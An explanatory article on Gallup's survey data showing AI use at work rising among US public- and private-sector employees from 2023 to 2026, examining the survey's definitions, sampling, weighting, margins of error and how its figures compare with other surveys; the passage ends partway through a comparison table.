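# Gallup's finding that AI use is rising among US workers

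## What did Gallup report about AI use at work?

On 11 March 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that 43% of public-sector employees in the United States, meaning those who work for federal, state or local government, used artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs at least a few times a year. The figure came from a survey in the fourth quarter of 2025 and was up from 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% in the second quarter of 2024. Among private-sector employees, the share at the end of 2025 was 41%.

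Christos Makridis, a senior researcher at Gallup, reported these numbers in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (2026). Gallup is a polling company that also sells workplace advice to employers, including on how to introduce AI. For its workforce survey, it questions more than 20,000 full-time and part-time workers online each quarter. They all belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of US adults whom the company recruits by random sampling.

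Makridis expected the result to surprise people, and there were reasons to think government would lag. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned of a severe shortage of digital expertise in government, including in AI. Makridis also cited data from Lightcast, a firm that tracks job advertisements, showing that under 0.3% of public-sector postings counted as AI-related, compared with under 2% for all employers. Government had hired few AI specialists, so the growth in use must have come mostly from people in ordinary government jobs.

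The release drew modest coverage. Semafor reported the 43% on the day it came out. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication on local government, also reported that the share of public-sector staff who use AI daily or several times a week rose from 10% in 2023 to 21%. In WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*, Mark Muro, who studies the digital economy at the Brookings Institution, allowed that four in ten workers might look disappointing after so many big claims about AI, but thought the rollout was fast by historical standards.

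Between the second quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, AI use rose by 26 percentage points among government employees and by 25 points among all US employees. The increase in government seems mostly to reflect the national one.

### What counts as using AI

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role and groups them by the answer. Total users are employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year. The 43% figure and most of the headlines refer to this group. Frequent users, including daily users, use AI at least a few times a week. Occasional users are the remaining total users, who use it a few times a month or a few times a year.

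Every daily user is also a frequent user, and every frequent user is also a total user, so adding the three percentages would count daily users three times. Total use is the sum of frequent and occasional use. At the end of 2025, 21% of public-sector employees were frequent users and 22% were occasional users, which gives the 43% total. In the private sector, 25% were frequent users and 16% were occasional users. If Makridis had led with frequent use, the main finding would have been that the public sector trailed the private sector by four percentage points.

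Coverage of Gallup's findings uses terms for AI use inconsistently. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in an Associated Press story that the Utah broadcaster KSL also carried, wrote that 21% of workers were using AI "at least occasionally" in 2023, but that figure is total use and includes people who used AI every day. "Adoption" is more confusing, because Gallup applies the word both to employees who use AI and to employers who have introduced it. When Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported a rise from 41% to 47% in the second quarter of 2026, the number was the share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI tools, not the share who used AI or the share of organizations that had adopted it. In one place, Gallup's own tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, wrongly presents the 49% of employees who report an AI-adopting employer as 49% of organizations.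 The two shares can differ because a company with 50,000 staff is far more likely to appear in a survey of employees than a shop with five.

At the end of 2025, 46% of employees were total users of AI and 49% said they never used it in their role. The remaining 5% or so presumably use AI less often than a few times a year or gave no usable answer. Subtracting total use from 100% therefore slightly overstates the share who never use it.

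### The national figures since 2023

Gallup has published the national series piecemeal, a quarter or two at a time.

| Quarter | Total use | Frequent use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Q2 2024 | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

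The first three readings in the table are a year apart, and those after the second quarter of 2025 are quarterly. The 13-point jump between 2024 and 2025 took twelve months, so it is not directly comparable to the one-point quarterly changes later in the table.

The 2024 figures are the hardest to find. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, the 2025 release that made the rise widely known, gives total and frequent use for 2023 and 2025, but only daily use (4%) for 2024. Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025) puts total use in 2024 at 27% and weekly use at 12%.

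In *AI in the Workplace*, Den Houter reported that nearly seven in ten employees in Gallup's 2024 survey never used AI and one in ten used it at least weekly, and described both figures as essentially unchanged since 2023. That description fits frequent use, which rose only from 11% to 12%, better than total use, which rose six points in Gallup's current data series. AI use began rising steeply after the spring of 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

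The table is also inconsistent with the March release. National total use in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 46%, but Makridis put the public sector at 43% and the private sector at 41%, and no weighted average of those two figures can reach 46%. Some employees, such as those at nonprofits, may belong to neither category, but they would have to use AI much more than everyone else to raise the average that far. The other possibility is that the sector analysis used a different base. It is safest to compare the two sectors only with each other, and national figures only with other national figures.

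Gallup's quarter labels can mislead because each covers three months, while the interviews take about two weeks near the middle. The survey for the third quarter of 2025 ran from 5 to 19 August, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The fourth-quarter survey ran from 30 October to 13 November, and the one for the first quarter of 2026 ran from 4 to 19 February. Second-quarter readings are from May. Gallup's tracking page labels points by month instead and uses the later month when a survey straddles two, so "Q4 2025" and "November 2025" are the same survey. A lone point marked "Jan" is an annual result and may not come from January. Axios had to correct a story that compared the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2024, because the earlier figure came from the second quarter.

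Publication adds a further delay. The public-sector figure was four months old when Makridis released it on 11 March 2026. By then Gallup had finished its February survey, in which national use was four points higher. The newest release, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), came out on 16 November, but the latest national figures on the tracking page date from August.

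### How the choice of measure changes the story

In a survey, Gallup found that more than half of US employees used AI at work in August 2026, but only about one in six used it daily.

In August, 16% of employees used AI every day, another 16% used it a few times a week, and 21% used it a few times a month or a few times a year. The remaining 47% used it less often or never. The 53% total for AI use combines the first three groups, so frequent and occasional users count equally. Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, consults an AI assistant on his own phone roughly once an hour during shifts in the electrical department. He counts the same toward the total as someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up two emails last spring.

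Total use is still a useful measure of how far AI has spread, because it distinguishes people who have tried a tool a few times from those who have never opened one. But it is a poor guide to how much work gets done with AI. Gallup seems to recognize this on its tracking page, where the "key finding" is the 32% who are frequent users. Gallup describes experimentation there as widespread and regular adoption as limited.

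Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of US workers who used AI at work roughly doubled, from 27% to 53%, and the share who used it daily quadrupled, from 4% to 16%. Daily use grew faster in relative terms because it started from a smaller base, but it gained only 12 percentage points, compared with 26 for total use.

News headlines emphasized different parts of Gallup's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025. TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* is accurate for daily use, which rose from 4% to 12%, but total use only slightly more than doubled, from 21% to 46%. Allwork.Space's *Half Of Workers Never Use AI, According To New Gallup Report* (2026) refers to the 49% who never used it. One quarter later, total use reached 50%, and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The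 last two headlines together suggest a large shift over about three months, but total use rose by only four percentage points.

### The plateau reading of late 2025

The only serious sign that the rise was ending came in the fourth quarter of 2025, when total AI use rose one point, from 45% to 46%, after rising five points the quarter before. In *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, Kemp described total use as flat and wrote that overall adoption appeared to be slowing, though frequent use was still growing.

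The local news site FingerLakes1.com ran the story as *AI use deepens, but adoption stalls* (2026). TechRadar went further with the headline *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?*, although it added that this was not the end just yet. O'Brien and Sanders also mentioned a possible plateau, but in discussing the technology sector. A plateau was more plausible there, because total use had moved only from 76% to 77%, and an industry in which three-quarters of employees already use AI has few potential new users left. In the workforce as a whole, about half had yet to start.

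Among all employees, the plateau did not last. Total use reached 50% in the next survey. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, presented this as the first time half of employed adults had reported using AI in their role. Total use was 52% by the second quarter of 2026, which Semafor also reported in *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), and 53% in August. It had risen seven points in the three quarters after growth had appeared to stop.

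Sampling error alone was reason not to read much into the pause. O'Brien and Sanders gave the fourth-quarter survey's margin of error as plus or minus one point. If the previous survey had a similar margin, as its similar size suggests, the margin on the change between the two is closer to 1.5 points. The measured rise of one point could therefore have been no rise at all, or a rise of more than two points. Over that quarter and the strong one that followed, total use grew by five points, or 2.5 points a quarter, close to the average of 2.6 over the five quarters from the spring of 2025 to August 2026. The most likely explanation is probably that the November survey came in a little low or the February survey a little high.

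Frequent use showed much less sign of a plateau than total use. Its quarterly gains since the spring of 2025 were four, three, two, two and two percentage points, so growth slowed somewhat and then held steady. Total use rose by five, one, four, two and one points over the same quarters.

Total use rose by only one point in the third quarter of 2026, the same gain as in the quarter that prompted talk of flatlining. The slowdown is clearer over a full year. Total use gained 12 points between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but only eight between the third quarters. Much of that difference arises because the later comparison excludes the five-point jump in the summer of 2025, and people have misread a single weak quarter before. But with 53% of employees already counted as users, gains of four or five points a quarter cannot continue for many years.

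## How does Gallup measure AI use, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Gallup measures AI use by asking workers a single question about their own use. The sample is large enough that chance should rarely move the national figure by more than about a point. The bigger doubts are about what people count as AI, whether they admit to using it, and whether people who join a polling panel resemble those who decline. These doubts apply much more to the 53% figure itself than to the finding that use has risen.

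### Who gets into the survey

Nobody can volunteer for the Gallup Panel. Since 2004, Gallup has recruited members by dialing random landline and cellphone numbers and by writing to random home addresses, usually taking one adult per household. Anyone who joins by mail needs a personal code that works only once. Gallup (2022) reported 110,000 active members and a typical recruitment rate of about 10%.

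Gallup selects its panel members at random, so it can calculate each member's chance of being in the panel and correct for it. Gallup points out that this chance is unknown in an opt-in panel, which people may join through an advertisement or a customer list.

Even so, the people who answer are an unusual group. About 40% of the members Gallup invites to a typical 15-minute survey complete it within a week. With a 10% recruitment rate, about four in every hundred people originally approached answer, and fewer once dropouts are included. This is normal for the industry. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a survey of its own panel.

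The workforce survey is also online only. Gallup says it can email about 80,000 of its roughly 100,000 panel members and must contact the rest by mail or phone. Workers without email probably use AI less than average, so leaving them out should raise the estimate slightly. But many people without email may be retired, and so would not be eligible for a survey of workers anyway.

Panel members are more likely to leave if they are under 30, have no education beyond high school, are Black or Hispanic, speak Spanish, or joined less than six months ago. Gallup offers some groups larger payments to stay (the average is around $5 a survey) and recruits replacements throughout the year. Weighting can restore the right proportion of high-school graduates, for example, but it can't correct for differences between the graduates who stay and those who leave. Someone who has filled in web surveys for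 years may be more at ease with computers than someone who quit after two surveys.

Gallup surveys roughly 20,000 workers every quarter, which must take a large part of its panel, so many people answer repeatedly. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, a working paper that follows the same workers over time, Makridis (2026) found that more than 60% of them appeared in at least two surveys.

### The question and its seven answers

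Before the question, respondents read a definition. It describes AI as any case in which a computer "does or enhances" a task that people usually carry out. Gallup then asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role?" There are seven possible answers. The first is "daily", and the next three are "a few times" a week, a month or a year. The last three are "once a year", "less often than once a year" and "never".

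Gallup counts anyone who picks one of the first four answers as a user. At the end of 2025, 46% of employees were users by this definition and 49% said "never". The remaining 5% or so picked "once a year" or "less often than once a year", so they have used AI at work at some time, but Gallup's headline figure leaves them out. Makridis puts them in his "never" group, which would make roughly 54% of the same workforce non-users.

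The top answer, "daily", also covers very different amounts of use. A worker who asks a chatbot one question each morning and a programmer who has an AI tool open all day would both choose it. Gallup ran into this problem when it designed a separate set of AI questions for its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* how interviewers tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. People who used AI once a day differed strongly in habits and attitudes from those who used it many times a day. Gallup split the category for the World Poll, but the workforce question still has a single "daily" answer.

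In the same interviews, Gallup found that an abstract definition of AI, about devices doing things "that usually require human thinking", confused people more than it helped. Participants mostly thought of chatbots and often left out search tools and predictive business systems. The World Poll now defines AI by examples, such as writing text or creating images, and names particular products.

The workforce definition is just as abstract. Read literally, it covers a spreadsheet that adds up a column, since a clerk once did that. Hardly anyone can be reading it that way, because nearly every office worker would then report using AI daily. American workers probably also have chatbots and similar tools in mind when they answer, though none of the 48 test participants was in the United States. If so, the series comes closer to measuring generative AI use than its wording suggests.

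Gallup also asks about AI use in a person's role without asking who supplied the tool, so using a chatbot on a personal phone for work counts. The question doesn't specify a period such as "in the past week", so a person who first tried AI a month ago has to guess which frequency fits.

### Weighting and the margin of error

Gallup weights the answers in two steps. It first gives each member a base weight that reflects their chance of selection, so someone with half the usual chance counts double. It then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly household survey, on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The usual method is raking, in which the statistician corrects the age mix, then the education mix, which slightly shifts the age mix, and repeats the corrections until the sample matches on every characteristic.

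Gallup describes its weighting targets as figures for all adults aged 18 and over, which would be odd for a sample of workers because that group includes retirees. Our World in Data's *Share of US employees who use AI at work* (2026), which republishes the series, describes the weighted results as reflecting employed adults. Both descriptions would be right if Gallup weights everyone who responds and then selects those with jobs.

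The list of characteristics does not include occupation, which matters a good deal here. Kemp reported that at the end of 2025, 66% of employees in remote-capable jobs (those that could be done from home) were total users, compared with 32% of other employees. A national total of 46% implies that about 41% of the weighted sample held remote-capable jobs. If the true share were 36%, total use would be 1.7 points lower. Weighting by education must remove some of this risk, since people with desk jobs are more likely to have degrees, but an error of that size would exceed the published margin of error.

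That margin covers only the luck of the draw. For a percentage from a weighted sample, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(D × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of respondents, and p is the share who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal. D is the design effect, which measures how much the weighting adds to the variance. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of error of the figure it would get by surveying everyone with the same method.

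The survey for the fourth quarter of 2025 had 22,368 respondents and a design effect of 2.26. Pollsters usually calculate the margin of error for a result of 50%, where it is widest. Without weighting, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 22,368), or 0.66 percentage points. Multiplying by the square root of the design effect, about 1.5, brings it to 0.99, which Gallup publishes as ±1.0.

Weighting widens the margin of error because it makes the result depend more heavily on some people than on others. Suppose half of a sample has a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3. The second group then accounts for three-quarters of the result, and a few unusual answers in that group shift the result more than they would in an evenly weighted sample. A common approximation for the design effect is n times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum. In this example it gives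 1.25, so 100 interviews are about as precise as 80 evenly weighted ones. Gallup's design effect of 2.26 means its 22,368 interviews were about as precise as 9,900 from a simple random sample.

In *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?*, Kemp (2026) gave these details for five surveys. The last column is the sample size divided by the design effect.

| Survey dates | Respondents | Margin of error | Design effect | Effective sample |
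|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–25 May 2023 | 18,871 | ±1.1 | 2.25 | 8,400 |
| 11–25 May 2024 | 21,543 | ±1.0 | 2.25 | 9,600 |
| 7–16 May 2025 | 19,043 | ±1.1 | 2.29 | 8,300 |
| 5–19 August 2025 | 23,068 | ±1.0 | 2.46 | 9,400 |
| 30 October–13 November 2025 | 22,368 | ±1.0 | 2.26 | 9,900 |

A change between two surveys is less certain than either survey's figure, because both figures contain error. For independent samples, the margin of error on the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or 1.4 points for August to November 2025.

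Many of the same people answer both times, though, so the samples are not independent. A panel with slightly too many AI users will probably have too many again next quarter, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. As an illustration, if half the respondents overlapped and their answers had a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error on the change would fall from 1.4 points to about 1.2, which is still larger than a one-point change.

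Rounding also makes small changes harder to measure. A reported rise from 45% to 46% could be an unrounded rise of anything from a tenth of a point to almost two points. The same is true of the latest rise, from 52% to 53%, but a five-point rise in one quarter is far too large to be sampling noise. Smaller groups have wider margins of error, and those for government employees are much wider than the national one.

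### Breaks in the data

Before 2025, Gallup ran its workforce survey every quarter but asked about AI only in the second quarter. Those annual readings don't show when most of the 13-point rise between May 2024 and May 2025 took place. A chart that joins them with a straight line suggests steady growth, but Gallup has no data on AI use from the months in between. Gallup has asked about AI every quarter since May 2025, but only the second and third quarters have come up twice in that time, so it is too early to know whether the answers vary with the season.

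The more serious break in the data is in the question of whether a worker's employer has introduced AI. Until May 2025, workers could answer only yes or no, so those who did not know had to guess. The share saying yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. In August 2025 Gallup added a "don't know" option, which 23% chose, while 37% said yes and 40% said no.

That is not evidence that employers are giving up on AI. Among workers who gave a definite answer in August, 48% said yes. Had the uncertain workers guessed in the same proportions, the old question would have shown a rise of four points. Had only about 30% of them guessed yes, it would have shown no change. It is impossible to tell from the answers which is right, and Gallup warns that results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The question about workers' own use did not change in this way, so this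 problem does not affect the figures for total, frequent and daily use.

The added "don't know" option also suggests that less senior employees had been guessing more often. In August 2025, 26% of employees without management duties said they did not know whether their organization had adopted AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders.

The share who don't know has since stayed at around one in five, while the share saying yes reached 47% in the second quarter of 2026. Kemp took the steady "don't know" share as a sign that adoption had grown, and that workers had not simply become better informed. This inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a worker who wrongly believed that the employer had no AI tools, and then heard about them at a staff meeting, would move from "no" to "yes". That would raise the "yes" share without changing the "don't know" share or the number of employers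 with AI.

### Why a Gallup researcher gets slightly different numbers

Makridis uses the same panel and question as Gallup, but the percentages differ slightly. In the working paper, frequent use is 9.7% in 2023 and 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 11% and 28% Gallup published. Both sources have it at about 12% in 2024. Total use in the paper is about 19% in 2023 and 28% in 2024, compared with 21% and 27% in Gallup's releases.

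The figures differ partly because Gallup includes everyone aged 18 and over, while Makridis keeps only workers between 20 and 65. The paper describes roughly 10,000 respondents to the AI questions each quarter, although its totals (33,743 workers, surveyed on average 2.41 times over six rounds) imply nearer 13,000. With a design effect like Gallup's, samples of either size have margins of error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the gaps are about what one would expect.

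The smaller sample suggests that Gallup's published margin of ±1.0 may be too narrow for the AI questions, however. If the sample is smaller only because Makridis excluded some ages and incomplete records, the published margin still applies. But if Gallup put the AI questions to only part of its sample, the margin for those questions should be closer to ±1.5, and small quarterly changes would be even weaker evidence of a real shift in AI use.

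Makridis assigns a survey of 19,043 people to the second quarter of 2024, but Gallup lists that number for May 2025. This is probably an error in the paper.

### AI use that workers miss or hide

Anton Dahbura, co-director of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, told WCBM that Gallup's survey probably undercounts AI use, because software companies are building AI into ordinary business programs and workers may not realize they are using it. The World Poll interviews support this, since people tended to think of chatbots and forget other kinds of AI. Gallup's 53% may be about right as a count of people who knowingly use AI tools, but it must be far too low as a count of everyone whose computer "does or enhances" a human task.

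Others may know that they use AI but prefer not to say so. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested this by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The method relies on people describing others more candidly than themselves. Reported use was about 30 percentage points higher for peers than for the students themselves. Kale told KQED that students do not want classmates to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work. But as KQED noted, students could also be overestimating how much others use AI, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

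Adding 30 points to Gallup's total would be a mistake, because a student who admits to using AI may be admitting to cheating, while many employers now encourage their staff to use it. Gallup also reaches workers through their home address or phone, without involving their employers, and they answer on a screen without an interviewer. Some workers whose employers forbid AI probably still hide their use. Techniques for drawing out honest answers might not help. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) found in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that these techniques sometimes confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

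Shame could distort the trend as well as the level. If AI use became more respectable between 2023 and 2026, some of the measured growth would come from users who had stopped hiding it. For them to account for half of the 32-point rise in total use, from 21% to 53%, true use in 2023 would have to have been 37%. That would mean more than four in ten users were hiding it from an online survey in 2023 and none were by August 2026. This seems very unlikely, but a few points of the rise could well have come about this way.

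### Over-claiming and careless answers

Workers may also exaggerate their AI use, particularly where managers have told everyone to use it. There is little direct evidence on this. The most useful clue is how Makridis's respondents changed their answers between surveys. Of the occasional users in one survey, 17.5% were in the "never" group in the next, as were 7.1% of frequent users.

Some of them had surely stopped using AI or changed jobs, and some may have slipped from a few times a year to once a year, which Makridis counts as never. The earliest surveys were also a year apart. But someone who uses AI a few times a year should give the same answer three months later, so some of the switching probably comes from inconsistent answers. The switching does not show whether the first answer was too high or the second too low.

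Random mistakes in survey answers distort small percentages more than large ones. Suppose that 2% of users wrongly deny using AI and 2% of non-users wrongly claim to use it. If true use is 46%, the errors nearly cancel and the survey shows 46.2%. But if 4% of workers really use AI daily and the same error rates apply, the survey shows almost 6%, because far more people can wrongly claim daily use than can wrongly deny it. Careless answering could therefore inflate the early daily figures most, in relative terms.

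### Answers written by AI

A newer worry is that some respondents are programs. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that fills in online questionnaires using OpenAI's o4-mini, a commercial language model. Westwood gave it an invented age, income, education and home state, and a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. It typed one key at a time, made typing errors, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard checks for inattentive respondents. Westwood urged researchers to reconsider relying on online samples that anyone can easily join.

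The experiment showed that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity in a managed panel for months. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's article rejected their reply.

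Estimates of actual contamination vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covered a study funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Westwood noted that Prolific had a financial interest and that outsiders could not examine its detection tool.

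In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used a better benchmark. They watched people take the survey in person, and 2.4% of those people failed the AI checks. When they gave the same survey on seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, between 76 and 205 people each, and some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked things up. The suspect responses also contained higher ratings of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, so contamination could shift the results of a survey about AI as well as add noise.

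None of these studies tested the Gallup Panel, which is much harder for a fraudster to enter. Each account requires a random phone call or a letter with a single-use code, so an impostor cannot create many accounts. These controls would not stop a genuine member from having a chatbot fill in the questionnaire and collecting the $5. Gallup's assurance that its recruitment keeps out bots dates from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

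## Do other surveys find the same rise?

Other surveys also find that more Americans are using AI at work. The figure from the longest-running of the other quarterly surveys has risen almost as fast as Gallup's since the spring of 2025. The share of workers who use AI ranges from 21% to 63% depending on the question, but most surveys find nearly the same share using it every day.

Gaps this wide are common in surveys of AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use for work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

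### The main surveys of workers

The closest match to Gallup's series is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Each quarter since August 2024, they have asked employed people aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI produces text, images or code on request, as chatbots do. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, put the share who do at 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, dated that figure to May and compared it with 40.7% in November 2025. The economists also publish the results on a website, the GenAI Adoption Tracker.

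Dolan (2026) reports in *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* that about 5,000 people answer each round. According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists copy the core questions and timing of the Current Population Survey and check their results against national employment and earnings to keep the sample close to the real workforce.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, used the exact wording of the RPS question. They surveyed 25,146 people, including workers over 65, in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. About 30% of workers used generative AI for their jobs by the end of March 2025, and the share was in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of that year.

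In September 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,010 workers, and 21% said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. In February 2026 it asked a different question, and 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*).

The newest official figure is higher than any of these. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reported that 55% of workers in a March 2026 household survey had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics seems to have no comparable figure. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has urged the government to add three AI questions to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month.

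The research group Epoch AI has run two surveys with the polling company Ipsos, but neither produced an overall rate of AI use at work. *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports on a March survey of 2,021 adults. Half had used AI in the past week, and about half of the employed people among them used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. If employed adults used AI at the same rate as everyone else, about a quarter of all employed adults would have used it at least as much for work. The share who used AI for work at all that week must be higher, since people who use it mostly for personal tasks may also use it for work.

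In July, Ipsos asked 1,106 workers about ten kinds of task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reported rates only among people who do each task, from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software.

The highest figures come from a quarterly poll for the broadcaster CNBC. SurveyMonkey (2026) reported that 29% of workers used AI every day, 34% used it less often and 37% never did, so 63% used it at least sometimes. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) dated the poll to July and put the sample at 1,686 workers and students.

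| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Period | Sample | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Employees 18 and over | AI in their role | At least a few times a year | Randomly recruited panel | 53% (August 2026) |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Workers | AI for any of 11 job tasks | Ever | Official household survey | 55% (March 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed people aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | None named ("do you use") | Commercial online sample | 45.2% (May 2026) |
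| Hartley and colleagues | Workers 18 and over | Generative AI for their job | None named ("do you use") | Commercial online sample | Mid-to-high 30s (late 2025) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Employed adults | Chatbots for tasks at work | "Ever use" | Randomly recruited panel | 38% (February 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Workers with one main job | At least some work done with AI | None named | Randomly recruited panel | 21% (September 2025) |
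| Epoch AI | Employed adults who used AI in the past week | AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks | Past week | Randomly recruited panel | About half of these users (March 2026) |
| SurveyMonkey | Workers | AI at work | Any frequency | Probably an open online panel | 63%, with 29% daily (July 2026) |

### Why the levels differ

Question wording affects the results more than anything else. Gallup and Pew both recruit their panels at random, and both surveyed workers in February 2026, yet Gallup found 50% using AI and Pew found 38%. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reported that Gallup's sample was 23,717 and its margin of error was 0.9 points. Pew surveyed 3,038 workers, so its margin is probably around two points. The 12-point gap is therefore too large to be due to chance.

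Pew asked only about chatbots, while Gallup asks about AI in general. A worker whose software transcribes meetings, or who relies on the AI summaries above search results, could count as a user for Gallup but not for Pew. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read those summaries, compared with 49% who use chatbots.

But respondents probably distinguish less between AI and generative AI than the definitions do. When Pew asked adults what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 3% search engines. Many of Gallup's respondents may also think of chatbots when they answer. Pew's procedure may have lowered its figure too. It asked about work only if people had already said they used chatbots, so the 40% of workers who said they didn't were never asked the question that might have reminded them of using one for their job.

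Pew found that 21% of US workers do at least some of their work with AI, a few weeks after Gallup found that 45% use AI in their role. Pew's question was much stricter. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a synonym might well answer yes to Gallup's question and no to Pew's.

The Census Bureau's question, by contrast, tends to raise the figure. The bureau defined AI broadly, with machine learning and voice recognition among the examples, and then asked workers about 11 tasks, which helps them remember uses they might otherwise forget. Only 37% of workers reported the most common use, searching for information or technical help, but the total reaches 55% because different people said yes to different tasks. Even so, it is reassuring for Gallup that an official survey came out five points above its own February figure rather than far below it.

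Much of the gap between Gallup and the RPS comes from infrequent users. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the RPS said they used generative AI for their job, and 35.2% had used it in the previous week, which leaves only 5.5% who used it less often. In Gallup's survey that month, 20% of workers were occasional users. Many people who use a chatbot twice a year would presumably answer "no" to the RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", but Gallup offers them an answer that counts them as users.

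The surveys' results are closer when the question is about the past week. In the Census survey, 70% of AI users, or about 38% of all workers, had used it at work on at least one day of the previous week. The RPS figure four months earlier was 35%. Gallup has no category for weekly use, so somebody who uses AI once a week must choose between "a few times a week" and "a few times a month". We should therefore expect its figure for frequent use, 28% in February 2026, to be lower than the other two.

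On daily use, the agreement is remarkably close:

- In November 2025, 12% of workers used AI daily in Gallup's survey, and 12% had used generative AI every day of the previous week in the RPS.
- In December 2025, a third of the generative AI users in Hartley and colleagues' survey used it daily, which is also about 12% of all workers.
- In the Census survey of March 2026, 24% of AI users had used it every day of the previous week. That is about 13% of all workers, the same as Gallup's figure for February.

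Of Gallup's three measures, daily use has the best support from other surveys. People can probably report a daily habit more reliably than a few uses spread over a year. The definition of AI also matters less for daily use, since most daily users must be using a chatbot or something similar.

SurveyMonkey's 29% doesn't match Gallup's results. In SurveyMonkey's July poll, 21% used AI several times a day, already more than the 16% who used it at least daily in Gallup's survey a month later. The July poll probably drew its respondents from an online panel without random recruitment, as a different study by SurveyMonkey (2026) did in February and March. People who answer surveys online for fun or money may use AI more than other workers do.

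That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the lowest figures also come from commercial online samples. Bick and colleagues use the survey company Qualtrics, and Hartley and colleagues use Dynata. Hartley and colleagues describe their sample as randomly drawn, but it includes only people who joined Dynata's panel. Both teams adjust their samples to resemble the workforce, which may be why their daily figures match those from Gallup and the Census Bureau. Three other surveys put daily use at 12% or 13% only a few months earlier, so it seems safest to treat SurveyMonkey's daily figure as an outlier.

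Age limits matter less, and adjusting for them should widen the gap slightly. The RPS leaves out workers aged 65 and over, who make up about 7% of American workers. Older people use AI less, so leaving them out should raise the RPS figure. If they were half as likely as other workers to use AI, including them would lower the figure by one to two points, and the gap with Gallup would grow from about seven points to eight or nine.

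### Direction and pace

Every survey that measured AI use more than once found higher use in its last reading than in its first. The best way to check how fast use is rising is to compare Gallup's figures for total use with those from the RPS.

| Quarter | Gallup, total use | RPS, generative AI for work |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 27% | – |
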